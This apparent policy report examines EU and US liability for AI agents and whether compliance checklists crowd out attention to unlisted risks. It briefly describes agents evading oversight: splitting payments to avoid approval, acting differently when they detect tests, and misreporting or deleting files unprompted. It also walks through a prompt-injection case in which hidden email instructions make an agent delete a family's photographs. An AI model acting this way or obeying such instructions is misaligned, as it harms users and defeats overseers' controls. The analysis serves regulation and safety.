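Developers of general-purpose models, on which most agents run, have separate duties under the AI Act and can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet them. The 2026 amendments describe such codes as having "limited legal effect", with no presumption of conformity, but a developer may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Pustozerova and colleagues call the code's commitment on serious incidents the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. The commitment applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, so a company that builds an agent on someone else's model has no duty under it.

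The Cyber Resilience Act covers more agents, because it applies to most software and devices that connect to a network, whether or not they use AI. Manufacturers must design these products securely, handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates. Products that follow a listed standard will also be presumed to comply. For some "important" products, including general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes, manufacturers that follow such a standard will be able to assess their own products instead of using an outside body. However, the act generally does not cover software that customers use only as an online service, which is how many companies sell agents.

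Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, provided the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. Following a general software security standard could therefore help a manufacturer satisfy the AI Act, so it matters whether the standard's drafters considered attacks such as prompt injection.

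### The new Product Liability Directive

Both acts mainly regulate what companies may sell. Victims can claim compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces one from 1985. It imposes strict liability, so a victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

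The 2024 Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. If a state misses the deadline, victims generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law to match it as far as they can. Delay is a real possibility, since France implemented the 1985 directive almost ten years late. A victim's rights may therefore depend on the country during 2027. Once every state has implemented the new directive, these rights should differ little between countries, because it forbids most stricter or looser national rules.

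### A deleted photo archive

Suppose a company launches an AI agent in the EU in March 2027, as a subscription service that sorts a household's email and files. An attacker sends a customer an email with hidden instructions that cause the agent to delete the family's photographs and their backup. A specialist recovers most of the photographs for €4,000.

An AI agent is a product under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software however a company supplies it, including through the cloud. The agent's developer counts as its manufacturer. The old directive would normally apply to an agent launched in 2025, but an update that substantially modifies the software can bring it under the new rules. Agents whose underlying models change often could come under the new rules quickly.

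The loss qualifies because the directive covers the destruction of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes, including the cost of recovery. Small changes to the facts would defeat the claim:

- If the customer could restore the photographs from a free backup, there might be no loss to compensate.
- If they belonged to a wedding photographer's business, the directive would not cover them.
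- If the agent had sent €4,000 to a criminal instead, the loss would be purely financial, which the directive also excludes.
- If it had published the photographs, the customer would need a claim under privacy or data protection law.

Only individuals can claim under EU product liability law. A business whose agent pays the wrong supplier must therefore rely on its contract or on national fault-based law. The Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

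The customer must next show that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning and relevant cybersecurity requirements. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. A warning that the agent "may make mistakes" would not by itself make an unsafe product safe.

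Several rules make the defect easier to prove. Under one, a court must presume the product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of damage. The presumption would not help the customer in March 2027, because the agent is not high-risk and the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements do not begin until that December. Ignoring a voluntary framework such as OWASP's list would not trigger it. Departing from a listed standard would not trigger it either, because a manufacturer may meet the legal requirement in another way.

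A court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use or if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. The customer can request that evidence after showing that the claim is plausible. If the technology's complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the customer need only show that a defect is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

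Disclosure helps only if the evidence still exists. A victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but the AI Act requires logs to be kept only for high-risk systems, and the minimum is six months. In this case, it might be impossible to establish which email caused the deletion unless the company had kept records voluntarily.

Blaming the attacker would not reduce the company's liability, because the directive does not allow a reduction for a third party's act if the product was also defective. The customer's own carelessness, such as refusing a security update, could reduce it. The company cannot exclude its liability in the subscription terms. If a defect in another developer's model contributed, the customer could seek the full amount from either business without first establishing which was at fault.

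### The state-of-the-art defence

The company could still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the company controlled the product. Lawyers call this the state-of-the-art or development risk defence. A court looks at the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so the company's own ignorance is irrelevant. Because the company can keep updating an agent, it still controls the product after launch, so knowledge gained then also counts.

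The defence would almost certainly fail here. Researchers had described prompt injection years before 2027, and attacks of this kind rank first on OWASP's 2025 list for agents. A voluntary framework can therefore be used against a manufacturer that never adopted it, as evidence that a danger was discoverable.

The defence also requires that the defect was impossible to discover, so it does not cover a known weakness such as prompt injection, even if no reliable fix exists. The company would have a better argument that the agent was not defective at all, because the public cannot expect software to resist every hidden instruction. This argument is weaker if the company could have taken a simple precaution, such as having the agent ask the customer before deleting thousands of files.

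The company would have a better case if the agent had deleted the photographs without instructions from anyone, in a way no researcher had ever observed. But a court would have to decide how specific the missing knowledge must be. If researchers knew that agents sometimes delete files without permission, the company might lose even though nobody had seen this particular sequence of actions. Member states may also restrict the defence. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it under the old directive, and the new one lets states keep such rules if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026.

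### What following a standard is worth in Europe and America

| | US negligence law | EU Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim must prove | Duty, breach, causation and loss | Defect, causation and damage |
| Carelessness | Essential | Irrelevant |
| Breaking a mandatory safety rule | In most states, negligence in itself if the rule was meant to prevent that accident | A presumption of defect, which the company may rebut |
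| Following a voluntary standard | Evidence of care | May help show that the product was safe enough, but creates no presumption |
| A danger nobody could have discovered | The victim must show that the harm was foreseeable | The company must prove that the defect was undiscoverable |
| Purely financial loss | Recoverable in some states | Not covered |

American plaintiffs can also bring strict liability claims over defective products, but courts there disagree about whether software is a product.

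The two systems differ most when a precaution costs more than the harm it would prevent. Suppose a filter would cost the company €500,000 a year and prevent 100 deletions averaging €4,000 each, a total of €400,000. Under Hand's formula, the company could reasonably leave out the filter, and its customers would bear the loss. Under the directive, the customers could recover the €400,000 if the agent was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The company might still leave out the filter, since paying the claims would cost less, but it would have a reason to look for a cheaper safeguard, even if no standard mentioned one.

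Following a voluntary standard protects a company less against European product claims than a defence like Ohio's does against data breach claims. Article 11 of the Product Liability Directive exempts a company if obeying a legal requirement caused the defect, but not if following a voluntary standard did. Even a company that obeys every mandatory safety rule gets no presumption that its product is safe.

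A listed standard may still help a company indirectly. If a high-risk agent met a listed cybersecurity standard, regulators would have to presume that it complied with the parts of Article 15 that the standard covered. A victim who wanted to use the presumption of defect would then have to show that the agent did not comply with Article 15 despite meeting the standard. The *James Elliott* ruling suggests that a national court could examine the evidence for itself, but the Court of Justice has not decided the point for product liability.

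## Whether working to a checklist draws attention from new AI risks

A company that builds AI agents can spend its engineers' time on the measures a framework lists or on dangers nobody has listed yet. If courts, customers and insurers reward only the listed measures, the company may neglect the unlisted dangers. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) describes renewed hopes for a "quick-fix solution" to software liability, in which a company would satisfy its duty of care by following NIST's standards. That would give companies more reason to do the listed work, but the effect on safety would depend partly on whether they kept up their other security work.

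### How rewarding one task affects another

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) is the standard economic analysis of this problem. One of its examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills being tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

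In a simple version of the model, a company puts effort t₁ into listed measures and t₂ into unlisted risks. Its total cost is

C = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + g·t₁·t₂.

The company gains b₁ from each unit of listed work and b₂ from each unit of unlisted work. The reward for unlisted work is usually above zero even if nobody audits that work, because the company still wants to avoid accidents and lawsuits.

The number g describes how the two kinds of work affect each other. Doing more of one makes the other harder if g is positive, perhaps because both need the same few engineers, and easier if g is negative. For example, logging that a company installs to pass an audit may also help it discover failures nobody had thought of.

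The company increases each kind of work until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in:

b₁ = t₁ + g·t₂ and b₂ = t₂ + g·t₁.

Solving these equations gives

t₁ = (b₁ − g·b₂) ÷ (1 − g²) and t₂ = (b₂ − g·b₁) ÷ (1 − g²).

| Rewards for listed and unlisted work | Effort if the tasks compete (g = 0.5) | Effort if they help each other (g = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.67 listed, 0.67 unlisted | 2.00 listed, 2.00 unlisted |
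| 1.5 and 1 | 1.33 listed, 0.33 unlisted | 2.67 listed, 2.33 unlisted |
| 1.5 and 0.8 | 1.47 listed, 0.07 unlisted | 2.53 listed, 2.07 unlisted |

Raising the reward for work on the checklist from 1 to 1.5 halves the amount of unlisted work if the two compete for attention, but increases it if doing one makes the other easier.

Even where the tasks compete, the company may become safer overall. With g at 0.5, each extra unit of listed work displaces half a unit of unlisted work, so the company becomes less safe only if a unit of unlisted work prevents more than twice as much harm as a unit of listed work. That seems unlikely for ordinary data security, where lists cover the most common causes of breaches, but nobody knows the ratio for AI agents.

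The last row of the table represents a complete legal defence like Ohio's. Such a defence also lowers the reward for unlisted work, because the company no longer pays for some of the harm that work would prevent. This reduces unlisted work even if listed and unlisted work have no effect on each other. An insurance discount for listed measures does not lower the reward for unlisted work, as long as the company still bears part of any loss.

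Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that if an unmeasured task is important enough, it may be best not to reward the measured one. They suggest this is why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, since the builder might earn it by being less careful. By the same reasoning, a legislature might do better not to offer a defence for following a framework that omits the main dangers.

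### What full compliance can leave open

*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examined what can go wrong at an organisation that does everything a standard requires and nothing more. A team of six read three US standards line by line, with at least three people on each. Four outside experts then assessed a sample of the problems the team found, weighted towards the most serious.

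| | Federal tax data | Payment cards | Electric grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls in the standard | 309 | 851 | 79 |
| Problems found | 81 | 46 | 21 |
| Problems the experts assessed | 20 | 20 | 9 |
| Confirmed | 17 | 18 | 1 |
| Plausible | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Rejected | 2 | 0 | 1 |

All four experts had seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists.

The tax standard let people see tax records only if they needed to know what was in them, but set no similar limit for computer systems. The researchers rated this gap a low risk, and the experts thought it plausible. It would matter more at an agency that let an AI agent search its records.

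Some rules gave organisations a reason to do less. Under the payment card standard, assessors had to make certain checks only if a company had installed automated monitoring, so a company could avoid failing them by not installing it. The grid regulator fined companies for violations they had reported themselves. The grid expert, who had helped write the standards, thought this discouraged companies from taking extra precautions that might uncover more violations.

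The study shows that full compliance can leave serious gaps, but not that organisations left them open. New York City's cybersecurity agency, which supplied two of the experts, already did more than the tax standard required. For example, it encrypted entire tax records, so the experts rejected a finding about unprotected names.

Compliance takes staff time that could go to other work. New York's compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for one tax-data audit. Another organisation in the study assigned 10% of its workforce to compliance. But these figures do not show what the staff would have done otherwise.

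### Whether organisations stop at the list

*Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 40 US security professionals in essential services such as health care and finance. All but three said their organisations had gone beyond what they believed compliance required, and only ten thought that compliance alone provided basic security. Organisations often added measures after a security incident, too late to prevent it. The sample was small, and many participants came through personal contacts or recommendations.

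Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme provides a larger sample. It certifies organisations that have five kinds of basic protection, including firewalls and software updates. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the government, surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Among the certificate holders, 76% had taken further steps beyond the scheme's controls. The figure was 63% for organisations with fewer than ten staff and 87% for those with 50 to 249. Work on the scheme's controls may compete more with further steps in a small firm, where the same person does both, though a small firm may also need less security.

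Certification does not seem to have made organisations complacent. Certificate holders rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for those never certified. But worried organisations may be more likely to seek a certificate. The most common main reason for first getting one was that government contracts required it. Two of the 33 organisations interviewed regarded the self-assessment as more of a tick-box exercise for winning contracts.

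These surveys make it look less likely that work on the checklist competes strongly with work outside it, but they do not show what similar organisations would have done without the rules.

### Voluntary and mandated spending in health care

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, come closer to making that comparison. They studied 2,386 US healthcare organisations over five years and estimated how proactive security investments and investments made in response to a breach each affected the rate of later security failures. Johnson (2013), in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, describes the organisations as hospitals.

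One version of the analysis used the estimated cost of security controls. In it, each extra unit of proactive investment was associated with a 4% lower failure rate where no legal mandate applied (a hazard ratio of 0.960), but a reduction of less than 1% where one did (the mandate multiplied the ratio by 1.032, to about 0.991). Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a class summary of the study, suggests that organisations may have focused on meeting the mandate instead of analysing their own threats.

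That may be evidence of crowding out, but the law may also have already made organisations fix the worst problems, leaving less for extra spending to prevent. The same analysis estimates that, at zero investment, organisations under a mandate had a 79% lower failure rate than those without one. The estimated weakening is also uncertain, since its standard error is more than half its size. The study therefore suggests that mandates reduce failures considerably, but it provides only modest evidence that they make voluntary work less effective.

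Another study by the same two researchers supports the same conclusion. According to Kroll (2014), the security firm that helped supply the data, the researchers found that mandates improved protection at the worst-protected hospitals. Hospitals that kept a security plan and regularly updated it got far more from their spending.

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, tested whether the effect of security measures depends on how seriously an organisation adopts them. They analysed 938 breaches across more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013. Security spending reduced breaches over time only at hospitals they classified as "substantive" adopters, which build new technology into their daily work, and not at "symbolic" adopters, which install it mainly to satisfy outsiders. The researchers could not observe this difference directly, so they inferred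 it from each hospital's characteristics and pattern of breaches. Part of the result therefore comes from how they grouped the hospitals.

### Basic controls and insurance claims

Insurance data suggest that the work on a security checklist is often worth doing. Pye Tait Consulting cite 2022 figures showing 80% fewer cyber claims among organisations with Cyber Essentials than among others with the same insurance policy. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* gives a more recent figure, with certified organisations 92% less likely to claim.

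These differences are too large to dismiss, but they probably exaggerate the effect of the controls. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024. The few that volunteer for certification, or that qualify for government contracts, may already be more careful than the rest.

Research by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan has the same weakness. It found that organisations that automatically apply secure settings to their servers and other systems were nearly six times less likely to have a cyber incident (Marsh McLennan, 2023). Its later research found that organisations that regularly practise responding to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious one (Shapefin, *Marsh McLennan Research Finds Cyber Incident Response Planning Reduces Breach Likelihood*). A drill may stop a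 small incident from becoming serious, but it does little to keep attackers out, so some of the difference is probably due to the kind of organisation that holds drills.

Basic security matters for AI agents too. Pustozerova and colleagues report that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheap, reliable methods such as phishing and stolen passwords to sophisticated attacks on AI models. A company would also be making a mistake if it studied unusual agent failures but neglected its passwords.

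No study appears to have measured whether working to an AI framework reduces a company's attention to other agent risks. There is some evidence that outsiders overestimate how well companies manage those risks. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

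### Agent risks that are hard to list

A list can name a danger without giving an assessor anything definite to check. Uninstructed actions by agents are an example. OWASP's agent list has an entry on rogue agents, and the federal practices of October 2026 deal mainly with this problem, but nobody can write a separate test for everything an agent might do without instructions.

General controls on a checklist can still limit the damage from risks it doesn't list. If an agent splits a $30,000 bill into smaller payments to avoid asking for approval, a daily spending limit restricts the loss even if no one foresaw that trick, while a rule against splitting bills helps only once someone has thought of it. Narrow permissions and a reliable way to stop the agent also limit the harm from unforeseen behavior, whereas a filter for one known attack may do nothing about the next one.

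Interactions among agents are harder to assess because each agent may be safe on its own. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and 100 can form 4,950, not counting larger groups. Pustozerova and colleagues note that agents combine tools, data and other agents while they run, so the conditions that cause an incident may never have existed during testing.

Suppose 100 shops use agents that order extra stock whenever a supplier's price rises, and the supplier's agent raises its price whenever orders increase. Every agent follows its instructions and could pass its own assessment, but together they drive up the price and cause a shortage. OWASP's list covers forged messages between agents and errors that spread from one agent to another, but this example involves neither. A shop's auditor would also have no access to the other companies' agents.

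Some agents may behave differently when they detect a test, which makes a good test result less informative. Suppose an agent evades a spending control in 1% of real tasks, but never in a task it recognises as a test. If it recognised none of 300 tests, an assessor would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one evasion. If it recognised 90% of them, only 30 tests could reveal an evasion, and the chance would fall to about 26%. More tests would help only if the agent failed to recognise some of them.

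None of OWASP's ten entries is specifically about this problem, although the one on rogue agents includes agents that misreport their actions. The October practices may help more, because they recommend watching for unexpected behaviour and protecting the monitoring systems. A company that monitors an agent in use depends less on how the agent behaved before deployment.

### How quickly lists go out of date

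The British government reviews the Cyber Essentials controls every year, and AIUC revises its agent standard every quarter. OWASP took four years to produce the latest edition of its web list. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that pace, it would grow eightfold in one year. In three years, an agent that can now finish a task that takes a person one hour could finish one that takes 512 hours, or about 13 working weeks.

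Task length measures what an agent can do, but risk also depends on how often the agent fails and what it can access. A 512-fold increase in task length therefore does not mean that agents would become 512 times as dangerous. An agent with the wrong permissions can delete a database in seconds, and a week-long task such as reading old journals may do no harm.

Better agents may also make fewer mistakes per hour. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a harmful mistake each hour. An eight-hour task then carries a risk of about 8%. If the hourly chance fell to one eighth of that 1%, the risk for the eight-hour task would be about 1%. Trout and colleagues report that reliability is improving more slowly than capability, so the risk per task may be rising, but more slowly than task length.

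Some items on a list also go out of date faster than others. In the 2020 audit, Stevens and colleagues found a payment card rule about "CGI scripts", an old way of running programs on a website. They recommended changing the term to "applications", because other applications could reach the same data. The tax standard still required regular password changes, even though research had shown that this encourages people to write their passwords down, so an organisation might have made a better decision without the rule.

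General wording, such as OWASP's "least agency", goes out of date more slowly, but compliance with it is harder to check. The tax standard required a review after any "significant change" without defining the term, so a reviewer could avoid the work by calling every change insignificant.

### Ways to protect work on unlisted risks

A legislature that wants to reward companies for following a framework could limit the defence to the risks the framework covers. Suppose a framework lists specific precautions against prompt injection but none against agents that split payments. A company that took those precautions would have a defence if hidden instructions in an invoice caused a loss, but not if its agent split a payment without being instructed to. Connecticut's verification programme already has a similar limit.

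This would preserve the legal reward for unlisted work, but the two kinds of work would still compete for engineers' time. In the model with g at 0.5, unlisted effort would be 0.33 instead of 0.07, but 0.33 is still only half its original level. The legislature would also have to define a covered risk narrowly. If naming "rogue agents" were enough, a company could claim the defence for almost anything its agent did. It would be safer to require a specific precaution against the failure that caused the loss.

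To deal with old lists, the legal defence of having followed a framework could expire a year after the framework's last revision, unless its publisher had reviewed it again. After that, following the old list would only be evidence of reasonable care. Only the defence should expire, since precautions such as narrow permissions remain useful. But publishers could renew a list without much thought, or rush a revision to meet the deadline. European standards bodies have already allowed drafters to skip a final vote to save time.

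Outcome tests reward any precaution that works, whether or not it is on a list. But passing the test then becomes the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. A developer could do something similar by training an agent on published test cases. Assessors can reduce this by keeping some cases secret and changing them often, but they also need to compare test results with how agents behave in use. Liability for actual harm does not depend on a test, although it works only if victims can sue and the company can pay.

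Incident reports can help checklist writers add a new kind of failure sooner after its first known case. Trout and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST, modelled on NASA's system for aviation safety. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that reports of near misses are also useful, but warn that reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting systems. Researchers also have to work out whether a failure in one agent is likely to occur in others, or a checklist could fill up with isolated accidents.

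Someone also has to act on the reports. Stevens and colleagues tried nine times over three months to tell the US tax agency about the problems in its standard, and received only automated replies. But when a member organisation passed their findings to the payment card council, the council's working group agreed to extend protections in the next version of its standard beyond the part of the network that holds card data. The grid expert suggested dropping fines for violations that companies report themselves, because punishing them would discourage reporting.

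A company could also have one team meet the framework's requirements and another look for failures the framework omits. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with stronger performance incentives for the first. The second team's pay and budget should not depend on audit scores, because the failures it finds may not affect those scores. This division would be difficult for a firm with only one or two security staff, which may need to buy the second team's work from outside.
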